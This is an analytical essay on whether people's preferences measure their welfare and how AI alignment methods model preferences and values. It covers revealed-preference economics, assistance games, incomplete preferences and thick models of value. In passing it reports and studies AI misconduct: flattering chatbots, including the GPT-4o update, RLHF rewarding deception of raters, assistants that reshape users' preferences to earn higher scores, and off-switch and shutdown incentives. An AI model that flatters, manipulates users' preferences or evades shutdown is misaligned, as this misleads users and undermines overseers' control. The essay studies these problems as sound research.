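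The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare from people's choices, without guessing what an idealised person would want. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect behaviour but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. One option counts as better for someone only if her choices favour it whatever those conditions are. They also set aside choices made when something impairs a person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her intentions.

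Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and cash valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. A student who behaved like the median in both conditions would prefer the mug to $2 and prefer $10 to the mug whether she was choosing or selling, so Bernheim and Rangel's method can rank the options in those cases. At $5 she would take the cash if she were choosing and keep the mug if she were selling, and the method can't rank the two without evidence that one of these choices involved an impairment.

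### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues mainly criticize what Hausman calls preference purification, which means trying to work out what people would have chosen if nothing had distorted their reasoning. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge*, want policymakers to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

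They ask the reader to imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently on the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. Nothing in this description guarantees that the cake's position would make no difference to SuperReasoner, because neither knowing everything about cream cake nor being good at logic settles how much one feels like eating it. If the effect persists under perfect reasoning, the counter's influence on Joe was not a reasoning error, and there may be no hidden true preference to recover.

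Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product on complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has presumably failed to get what she wanted. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking for the choice between an apple and a chocolate bar.

Fumagalli answers that a theorist can say which preferences are informed and consistent without assuming that any inner agent holds them. He cites Bernheim's later work, which counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misjudged the options in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Bernheim also accepts that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly argues that preference purification needs no inner agent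 if it relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons).

The charge seems fair against proposals that assume people's choices reflect a complete and stable ranking. It has less force against Bernheim, who doesn't assume one, but his approach gives no answer when the setting changes what people choose and nobody has shown a mistake. Fumagalli replies that such cases still leave bounds, as with the mug, and that people are often willing to correct intransitive choices once they notice them. An AI developer could face many such cases, since the order, length and tone of replies can all affect what users pick.

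### Does every repair bring in an outside value judgment?

Critics often claim that each of these repairs relies on someone else's idea of what is good for the person. The table lists what someone has to decide for each repair.

| Repair | Decision that somebody must make | Can the person's own attitudes settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false belief | Which facts matter | Usually: tell her and see if she changes her mind |
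| Remove an inconsistency | Which conflicting choice to drop | Sometimes: she may revise one when she notices |
| Ignore the setting | Which features of the setting are irrelevant | Partly: she may agree that shelf position shouldn't matter |
| Discount a craving | Which of her attitudes has authority | Only if she has a view about her own wants |
| Discount an adapted preference | Which circumstances nobody should have to get used to | Hardly: the circumstances may have shaped those attitudes too |
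| Exclude malice | Which motives deserve no weight | No |

So the claim is too strong as it stands. Telling the student that the exam counts and asking him again imposes almost nothing on him. It does assume that his informed preference matters more than his uninformed one, but he would probably agree. By contrast, asking malicious people what they prefer gives no reason to exclude their malice. The adaptive case is almost the same, although someone could introduce the villagers to other ways of living and ask them afterwards. If they became discontented, that would be some evidence about what was good for them, unless one suspects that the programme caused the discontent.

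Fumagalli grants that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on assumptions about what welfare is. He attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is both descriptive and evaluative, and argues that rival theories would face the same contested cases. He is probably right, but then advocates of preferences lose one argument for their approach, that it lets economists avoid judgments about what is good for people, since the decision to treat preference satisfaction as welfare was itself such a judgment.

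### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman argues that even informed and rational preferences do not constitute well-being but can be good evidence of it, so much of the practice of relying on preferences can continue. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that treating preferences as evidence makes welfare economics independent of any philosophical theory of well-being. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions for preferences to be good evidence. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own good when they choose.

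Each condition corresponds to one of the earlier problems. The pie eater fails the first, and the villagers near Mahabubnagar perhaps fail the second. Sen's boy, who would have taken the small apple, fails the third, though that is no criticism of him. The third condition also excludes most paid comparisons of AI replies. A hired rater who prefers the explanation to the solutions isn't choosing for herself, so her choice is evidence of what she thinks is good for a stranger, or of what the guidelines require.

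Hausman concedes that nobody can tell whether these conditions hold without some notion of what is good for people. He thinks common beliefs are enough, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch objects that these beliefs support other measures just as well, including life expectancy, literacy rates and surveys of life satisfaction. When these measures disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor the choices. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) adds that somebody still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or the best available. These objections weaken the case for relying on preferences alone, but they don't affect the narrower point that a choice made in ignorance is worse evidence than one made with knowledge.

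### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media gives the clearest test of whether behaviour is good evidence, because ranking systems there learn mainly from clicks, likes and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one in February 2023. It surveyed 806 users about tweets collected from both of their feeds. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones.

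A defender of the preference theory could accept all of this. What users do and what they say they want both indicate their preferences, and the study can be read as showing that Twitter measured the wrong indicator. The study did not measure whether anyone's life went better. Re-ranking the tweets by users' stated preferences made the feed less angry and hostile, but may also have increased the share of opinions that users already held. Someone who thinks that meeting opposing views is good for people would consider that a drawback, whatever users said they wanted.

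*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment that comes closer to measuring welfare. Before the 2018 American elections, researchers randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. These users reported higher well-being and became less polarised, but they also followed the news less. Whether they were better off overall depends on how much following the news matters. They had chosen to use Facebook, so their behaviour alone would have suggested that losing it could only hurt them.

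### Flattery

Chatbots can have the same problem when they tell users what they like to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thought its changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

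This is one company's account of one failure, and because the update contained several changes, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. Users also complained loudly after the model's wide release. Their considered reaction to its general behaviour differed from the reactions recorded in testing, though both were preferences.

Controlled experiments give better evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.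 But they also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, and participants regarded those chatbots as unbiased.

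Hausman's first condition explains much of this. People who mistake a flatterer for an impartial adviser have a false belief about what they are choosing, so their choice is poor evidence of what is good for them. But both sets of experiments measured attitudes and intentions over short periods, not what later happened to people's friendships or opinions. The claim that being less willing to apologise left someone worse off also assumes that they should have apologised. That is plausible on average, because the chatbot had heard only one side of the story, but it will be false for some participants.

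### When a system changes the preferences that score it

Kanwal and Tran dispute the assumption, made so far, that a user's preferences are fixed. They argue that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with their surroundings, including AI systems. They also describe preferences as layered. A student may have a short-term desire to finish the exam, a practical goal of passing the course, an idea of himself as an honest person, and a general value such as achievement. All four can change, and they can conflict.

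Their evidence that AI systems cause such changes is mostly indirect. They cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which altering the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed in their own posts. The shift was very small, and expressing an emotion in a post is different from having a preference. They also cite work in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. Their own paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

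Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, model a person's reward function, the rule for scoring outcomes, as something the system can affect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that rule stays fixed. The following invented scores illustrate why this matters. The student begins the term wanting to learn. He goes on wanting to learn if the assistant coaches him, but comes to want shortcuts if it hands him solutions all term.

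| What the assistant does | Score by the wish to learn | Score by the wish for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches him | 8 | −2 |
| Hands over solutions | −4 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Coaching is best when judged by the preferences he starts with. But a system scored by the preferences he ends up with gets 8 for coaching and 10 for handing over solutions, so it does better by turning him into someone who likes shortcuts, even without any intention to manipulate him. According to Kanwal and Tran's account of Carroll and colleagues' analysis, existing methods make this choice of standard implicitly. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour the person's early preferences, RLHF favours his evaluations during or after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages him at the moment.

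Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that allows only policies at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might have. In the table, coaching is worse than inaction judged by the wish for shortcuts, and handing over solutions is worse judged by the wish to learn. The rule therefore allows the assistant only to do nothing, which prevents teaching as well as manipulation.

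Kanwal and Tran want to permit some influence and set limits on it. Their system would try to improve a person's true well-being, which they take to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, so they have already left the pure preference theory behind. One of their limits concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. If D(t) measures that conflict at time t, the system must keep the total

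D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

below a fixed tolerance, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflicts less weight. Another limit is that the person should endorse the whole course of events from the standpoint of the preferences he has at the end.

Both limits can fail when a person's values change. A student who stops caring about honesty and learning no longer feels any conflict when he asks for solutions, and by the end of term he may endorse having received them. The assistant could therefore meet both conditions by eroding his better values, much as hardship could lead the women near Mahabubnagar to accept dirty water. Kanwal and Tran add requirements meant to guard against manipulation and distorted beliefs, and the proposal depends heavily on these. Somebody then has to decide how far an assistant may change a student over a term, and whether coaxing him into liking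 hard work counts as manipulation or teaching.

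## Can a richer ranking or utility function represent a person's values?

A person's preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for her and still be a full record of what she cares about. The preferentist approach treats them as a full record, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that they are. They describe preferentism as a cluster of four theses rather than a single theory, and say most alignment methods assume at least two. The table lists each thesis with their main objection to it.

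| Thesis | Main objection |
|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function | People depart from this in systematic ways, and one number cannot represent values that lack a common scale |
| Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility | Rationality does not require complete preferences, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable |
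| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences | Her preferences change, conflict across contexts and may be unacceptable |
| Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences | Adding preferences together hides disagreement about values and norms |

Their objections share the premise that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A developer who doesn't know the reasons may misjudge new cases, as with the resignation letter.

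### From values to a decision

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. In the "evaluate" stage, a person judges the options separately by each relevant value. In the "commensurate" stage, she weighs these judgments against one another in context to form an ordering, which may leave some options unranked. In the "decide" stage, she picks an action that roughly satisfies the ordering. The model is meant to describe people, not as a design for AI systems, and it allows for habits that skip the first two stages.

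Suppose a rater judges three replies to the student with the take-home exam, giving marks out of ten. The marks are invented.

| Reply | Learning | Honesty | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the solutions | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| B: explains the method | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| C: refuses | 3 | 10 | 0 |

To commensurate the marks, she rules out any reply that scores below 5 for honesty and adds the other two marks. This eliminates A, and B beats C by 12 to 3. If the student is using an old exam for practice, A's honesty mark rises to 10, and its learning mark rises to 6 because he can check his attempts against the solutions. A then beats B by 15 to 12.

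A utility function can reproduce all of this by assigning one number to each reply in each situation, but the three-stage model does better when the situation is new. If the university starts letting students consult any source in graded exams, only the honesty marks need to change. A can then be considered again, with 11 points, but B still wins with 12. The numbers for the old situations can't be used to predict this result unless the developer has also recorded what they depend on.

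### The broad definition of preference

Preferences seem able to represent more of a person's values if they are defined as the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines them in *If We Succeed*, as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A future in which a student cheats differs from one in which he earns the same grade honestly, so anyone who cares about honesty can rank the second above the first. Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence of these preferences.

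He deliberately avoids the word "values". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says "preferences" seems to avoid preconceptions about morality. He also thinks putting values into machines is a mistake, because they are so difficult to get exactly right and errors could be catastrophic. In his view, machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

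Ranking whole futures also answers an objection to the reward functions that AI developers normally use. These add up a reward for each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the state of the world and a is the action at each step. If the student promised on Monday to work alone, handing in copied answers on Friday breaks a promise. The reward for Friday depends only on Friday's state and action, so it cannot register this unless the state includes a record of the promise. A utility function over whole histories has no such difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend reward machines, which track what has happened so far and adjust the reward accordingly.

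### Assistance games

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for building machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, express these principles mathematically. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is whatever else determines the reward, such as the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it observes the person.

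Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that the student wants to learn the material and that he only wants to check his answers. Explaining the method is worth 10 points in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 6. Sending the solutions is worth −4 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of 3. Asking him what he wants loses 1 point for the time it takes but lets the assistant then give the best reply, so it is worth 9 in either case, and the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure that he wanted to learn, explaining straight away would be worth 9.6 on average, so it should explain without asking.

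The same uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the assistant is about to send the solutions, and stopping it is worth 0. Sending them regardless is worth 3 on average, while letting the student stop it is worth 5, because he will do so only when he wants to learn. The advantage shrinks if he often presses "stop" by mistake. Russell reports that, in general, a machine uncertain about a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to allow itself to be switched off.

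Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in a version of the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person knows which house she wants, and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. A simulated player working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the player completed 79.8% with 158 actions, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced assistants that built at most 7%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

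Laidlaw and colleagues consider assistance games a possible replacement for RLHF, which rewards a model for deceiving raters if the deception earns high marks and gives it little reason to ask questions. Their experiment shows that a machine can act well while uncertain which of an enormous number of goals is correct. But the researchers defined the goal as a grid of blocks, with a point added for each correct placement and subtracted for each wrong one, so the experiment cannot show that human values have the form the game requires.

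*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the games to chatbots and writes θ in ordinary language, using a language model to simulate the user. In principle, θ could then be "he wants to understand the method, and he promised his tutor to work alone". Unlike a bare ranking, this includes reasons, so this version moves some way from preferences towards values written as text. The game still needs a rule that turns the sentence into a number for each outcome.

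### What finer descriptions cost

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. She seems to rank an apple above nothing in one case and below it in the other. In a similar case from Hausman, someone prefers bread to cereal when there is butter, but cereal to bread when there is none. A defender of such rankings can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "bread without butter" count as separate options.

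But somebody has to decide which differences count. If the day of the week also counts, the guest never faces the same options twice, so none of her choices can contradict or predict another. Even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits her behaviour perfectly but does not predict what she will buy on her next trip.

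Data can show which differences matter in common situations, where developers have many choices to compare. If thousands of guests leave the last apple on every day of the week, the data will show that the day makes no difference. Data helps less in rare situations, but a person who understands why a guest left the last apple can still predict that she will also leave the last slice of cake.

### Why behaviour cannot fix the utility function

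Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing what a person would do in every situation would not be enough to work out what she wants. They divide the person into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so her behaviour alone cannot show which reward function is hers.

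Three explanations fit the behavior of a student who always asks for solutions, and nothing he does will ever rule one out. He may want solutions and be competent at getting what he wants. He may hate receiving them and always do what satisfies him least. Or he may want nothing and have a fixed disposition to ask.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't exclude the last two, though scientists would usually dismiss them as needlessly strange. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a sensible account into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, which together leave the behaviour unchanged. The account on which the student wants nothing is simpler than a realistic one, which has to include his biases. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming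 language, which nobody has defined exactly, so the results are partly informal. Still, in the worst case, a machine that acts on its inferences without further assumptions may do at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

Nobody takes the perverse account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about one another that observation alone does not supply, and that a machine would need them too. Russell partly agrees, arguing that a machine has to allow for the limits of human thinking because one that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people's errors come from a sensible use of limited time and memory, which they think may avoid the problem.

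An AI system can also learn more from a person's behaviour by assuming that she is trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a class of assistance games in which there is a limit to how well ordinary inference from behaviour can do. If the person chooses her actions to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them that way, it can identify her goal in a single step, even when she is choosing between actions that would do the task equally well. The paper demonstrates this on a simple block-building task, and the gain depends on the robot being right that she is teaching.

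These assumptions are mostly uncontroversial in everyday cases, but they become contentious when an observer has to decide whether someone is making a mistake or wants something unusual. Laundering preferences raised the same difficulty.

### Values without a common scale

All of these models assume that a utility function exists. In the practice version of the exam, A scored 6 for learning and 9 for time saved, while B scored 8 and 4. Adding the marks treats a point of learning as worth a point of time saved. If a point of learning is instead worth w points of time saved, A scores 6w + 9 and B scores 8w + 4, so B wins only when w is above 2.5. A utility function must have a single value of w, at least for each context.

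Values are incommensurable when no such rate always applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who hold that people sometimes cannot put their values on one scale and that their reasons do not always settle which option is better. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have what they call a preferential gap, neither preferring one option nor regarding them as equally good. If she were indifferent, an extra $500 for staying should make her prefer to stay, but with a preferential gap she may still prefer neither.

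Several formal tools can represent such gaps. A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A vector-valued reward keeps a separate number for each value. For example, A is (6, 9), B is (8, 4), and a refusal, at (3, 0), is worse than both. Interval-valued utilities give each option a range and rank two options only when their ranges are far enough apart. Conditional preference networks record rankings that depend on circumstances, such as "B over A if the exam counts".

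A vector alone leaves too much unranked, because even a tiny loss on one value blocks a comparison. One remedy is to use a range of exchange rates and rank two options only when every rate in the range gives the same order. A ranks above B at every rate if w lies between 0.5 and 2. If w lies between 1 and 3, A ranks higher at the low end and B at the high end, so the pair stays unranked.

The calculation resembles an assistance game, but a machine in such a game attaches probabilities to the rates. If it gives w equal chances of being 1 or 3, A averages 21 and B averages 20, so it will send the solutions unless it can learn more. That is reasonable if the student has a definite rate that the machine does not know. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that doubt about which utility function a person has differs from doubt about whether she has one. If her values are incommensurable, the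 machine is trying to estimate a utility function that does not exist, and asking more questions will not uncover one.

Someone who cannot choose between two countries might still have a ranking she hasn't discovered. Russell allows for people who don't know their own preferences, and many people do stop hesitating when they learn more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete. Outsiders often can't tell whether a person has an undiscovered preference or none at all. Mistakes about this matter more when the stakes are high, because a system that fills in a missing preference about a career or a country may steer someone towards an option she has not judged to be better.

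### The money pump

Some decision theorists think that a rational person cannot have such gaps, because others could exploit her. Suppose the woman in the example can stay at home with her savings intact. A broker offers to exchange this for a place abroad. She can't rank the two, so her ranking doesn't rule out the exchange, and she accepts. The broker then offers to return her home for $500. She can't rank that option against living abroad either, so she may accept again. If she does, she ends up where she started, but $500 poorer.

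Complete preferences would protect her. If she gives staying the number 10 and staying with $500 less the number 9, then any number she gives to moving is above 9, so she refuses to go back with $500 less, or below 10, so she never leaves. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of this argument and uses completeness to derive the other axioms of expected utility theory.

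They answer with a rule from Elliott Thornley, under which an agent never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. The woman may stay or go, but if she turns down staying home with her savings intact, she must later refuse to return home $500 poorer. Sami Petersen's more formal rule is meant to protect agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps in general. The drawback of such rules is that choices depend on the past. Another woman who is already abroad, and who never had the chance to stay home with her savings intact, may accept the same $500 deal. Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still ahead should matter, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rules give strong reason to doubt that assumption. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires, because he is concerned with how advanced AI systems will behave.

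The dispute affects AI design because complete preferences can give a system a reason to manipulate its users. An assistant that scores higher on easy requests than hard ones, and tries to maximize its total score across conversations, gains by persuading users to ask easier questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should have complete preferences within each context and none between contexts. It would then do each task well without trying to influence which task it gets.

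In an exchange with Zhi-Xuan after the paper appeared, Jeremy Gillen argued that such gaps will not last in an agent that can commit to a plan in advance. His example was an AI with an off switch, but the argument also applies to the woman. Suppose she has a 90% chance of getting a job at home. She prefers staying with a job to staying without one, and cannot rank moving against either. If she waits for the news and then tosses a coin to decide whether to move, she has a 45% chance of staying with a job, a 5% chance of staying without one and a 50% chance of moving. She could instead commit to moving if she doesn't get the job, and to moving with probability 4/9 if she does. Her chance of moving is still 50%, but her chance of staying with a job rises to 50% and her chance of staying without one falls to zero. This plan is better by her own ranking, but it makes her move whenever she doesn't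 get the job, as if she preferred moving to staying without one. By the same logic, Gillen's AI would arrange its own shutdown whenever its luck was bad.

Zhi-Xuan doubted that an agent should assign probabilities to its own future decisions, and pointed out that Thornley had acknowledged cases like the off switch as a limitation. Gillen thought that an agent following Petersen's rule behaves as one with complete preferences could, which would make the gaps in its preferences useless to designers. Petersen's side replied that the agent could have made a different choice at the start. So it is unsettled whether gaps can keep a powerful agent from meddling with its instructions. The case for respecting gaps in people's preferences is stronger, because a person can avoid the broker by remembering what she gave up, and an assistant can help her remember without ranking the two countries for her.

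### Which objections apply to every preference model

Incommensurability counts against models that give each outcome a single number, but not against partial orders, which can leave two outcomes unranked. The broken promise example is a problem only for rewards added up step by step. Neither objection rules out single numbers everywhere, because they work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

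The missing reasons are a problem for every kind of ranking, since "A and B are unranked" omits them just as "B over A" does. A partial order can also represent preferences as malicious as those in a complete one, and neither kind shows which of a person's changing preferences a system should follow. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies more broadly, to anyone who infers motives from behavior alone, including an observer who works backwards through the three-stage model from a rater's choices to her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts behind them.

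Vector-valued rewards fall between the two groups. A vector with separate entries for learning and honesty records something about why B beat A. But giving A a 0 for honesty took judgment, which depended on knowing what the university allows and what counts as passing off someone else's work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about helpfulness, which requires working out what a person is trying to do and judging whether an action helped. A vector can store such judgments, but a system facing a new kind of exam also needs a way to make them.

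## What is a thick model of value, and how would an AI system use one?

A mark of 0 for honesty records a judgment without the knowledge behind it. Thick models of value are meant to store that knowledge too, so that a system can judge cases nobody has marked. Edelman and colleagues want such models for institutions as well as chatbots. They use "full-stack alignment" to mean aligning AI systems and the organisations around them at the same time, because a system that faithfully serves a badly directed company can still do harm. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection with others. The recommender system measures her engagement, the company tracks daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, so nobody further up can tell whether she found connection.

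### What the model has to do

Edelman and colleagues say a thick model should resist distortion, which means distinguishing values and norms from the tastes, fads and addictions that show up in the same behaviour. It should also distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from changes that pressure or manipulation produced.

A thick model of value should represent what people value together, such as trust within a community, and not only what satisfies each of them separately. One of the paper's examples is schooling. Political pressure concentrates on test scores, so voters compare plans to raise scores, and none of their options reflects a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens.

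Finally, a thick model should generalise. If it contains the justification for a value, an AI system can apply that value in situations nobody foresaw, and people can trace the system's decision back to something they had already endorsed.

Edelman and colleagues use "thick model of value" only for structured approaches that meet these requirements, so the claim that thick models generalise well is nearly true by definition. Proponents need to show that some particular structure meets the requirements. A detailed, well-organised database of values would not count as thick if it misled an assistant in every new case.

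### Four ways of adding structure

The paper compares its structure for values to a grammar and to a type system, the part of a programming language that can reject an attempt to add a number to a word. It describes four kinds of constraint. They are easiest to compare using one value, learning, and one norm, that students do graded take-home exams without help.

A model can restrict what a value is about or what form it takes. If it admits only criteria that people regard as part of living well, learning qualifies when the student thinks understanding things is part of a good life, but getting the certificate does not if he wants it only for the job it leads to. For norms, the model might require each entry to name a situation and an act. The exam norm names both, but "The AI should be fun", a statement from the public consultation on an AI constitution, names neither.

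Another constraint ties entries to what people do. The exam norm meets this constraint because universities announce it, students expect it of one another, and those who break it risk a penalty. Handing in an exam during the last hour may be just as common, but nobody thinks students ought to do it, so it is only a habit. Learning meets the constraint if people came to value it by working through real choices, or if they accept it as justifying what someone did. If a student turns down a friend's answers because she wants to work the problems out herself, even students who would have taken the answers understand her reason.

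A model can also test entries for fitness, meaning some benefit that hardly anyone disputes. Learning does well on this test because it helps people in most occupations and periods, whereas knowing last year's exam questions helps few people, and only briefly. A norm can be tested, as in social contract theories, by whether the people who live under it could justify it to one another. Students could probably justify a ban on outside help, since they all gain from grades that employers trust. They would struggle to justify allowing help only from paid tutors.

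The remaining constraint allows an entry only if it improves on another. A student who cared about high marks may come to care about understanding, and realise that marks had mattered to him as a sign of it. The new value corrects an omission in the old one. A norm improves on another if it reliably leaves the group better off. If a university bans all AI help and many students secretly ignore the ban, the honest ones fall behind. A norm that allowed explanations but not copied solutions would be better if students followed it.

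Edelman and colleagues note that many theories combine all four tests, but do not say what should happen when the tests conflict. For example, a group of friends may have a code of silence about cheating. The code is a norm by the test of practice, because members expect silence of one another and punish informers, but they could hardly justify it to the students it harms. Someone has to decide which test prevails, and that decision is also open to the complaint that such filters impose values on people.

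### Taylor, Chang and Velleman

The distinction between values and other grounds for choosing comes mainly from the philosopher Charles Taylor. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) summarises his view by defining values as criteria used in choice that are not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, a person choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend looks for one that is open and allows some intimacy. Both criteria affect her choice, but only intimacy is something she wants to honour or cherish.

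Taylor also supplies the idea of an "epistemic gain", an improvement in which a person moves from one value to another that corrects an error or omission in the first. The person can justify the move by saying what the earlier value missed, without appealing to a supreme moral principle. Klingefjord and colleagues take from Ruth Chang the idea that a more comprehensive value can reconcile two that conflict. For example, honesty and tact often conflict, and respect for the person one is talking to can explain when each should come first.

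A reconciling value may not always exist, which fits Chang's view that reasons can leave a choice unsettled. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts, especially over power, will have no such value. For these they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as a vote. A vote would bring back the counting of preferences that they hoped to avoid.

As Edelman and colleagues present J. David Velleman's fitness test, values are patterns of goodness that remain beneficial across people, contexts and periods. Honesty is a value because it remains beneficial in this way. This test fits poorly with Taylor's definition. Money is useful to almost everyone almost everywhere, so it should do well on Velleman's test, but the paper gives "acquiring wealth" as an example of something merely instrumental that a model should leave out. A developer who followed both philosophers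 would have to decide which was right about money.

### Criteria and judgments of wisdom

Klingefjord and colleagues store a value as a short list of things a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, keeping only those she considers part of living well. A chatbot interviews people to obtain these lists. If someone begins with "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices he has made and what he paid attention to in making them. Each list goes on a "values card". Three of the paper's cards concern honesty. One is about doubts over the evidence for a claim, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and the third about whether one's words feel authentic. To link the cards, participants read stories, written by a language model, about someone who moves from one value to another in a given context, and say whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers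 draw an arrow to the wiser value. A trial with 500 Americans produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used on links between web pages. It also counts indirect support, so if C is wiser than B and B is wiser than A, the vote for B also raises C's score.

### Capabilities

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from what people are able to do and be. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, and write

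b = f(x; s, c),

where x is a person's resources, c her own characteristics, s the conditions of her society, and f the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is a list of "functionings", the things she manages to be or do. An older woman can read the books she likes if she can get to a library, if she can see and has learned to read, and if no social norm keeps her from borrowing. Her freedom is the set of all the lists she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

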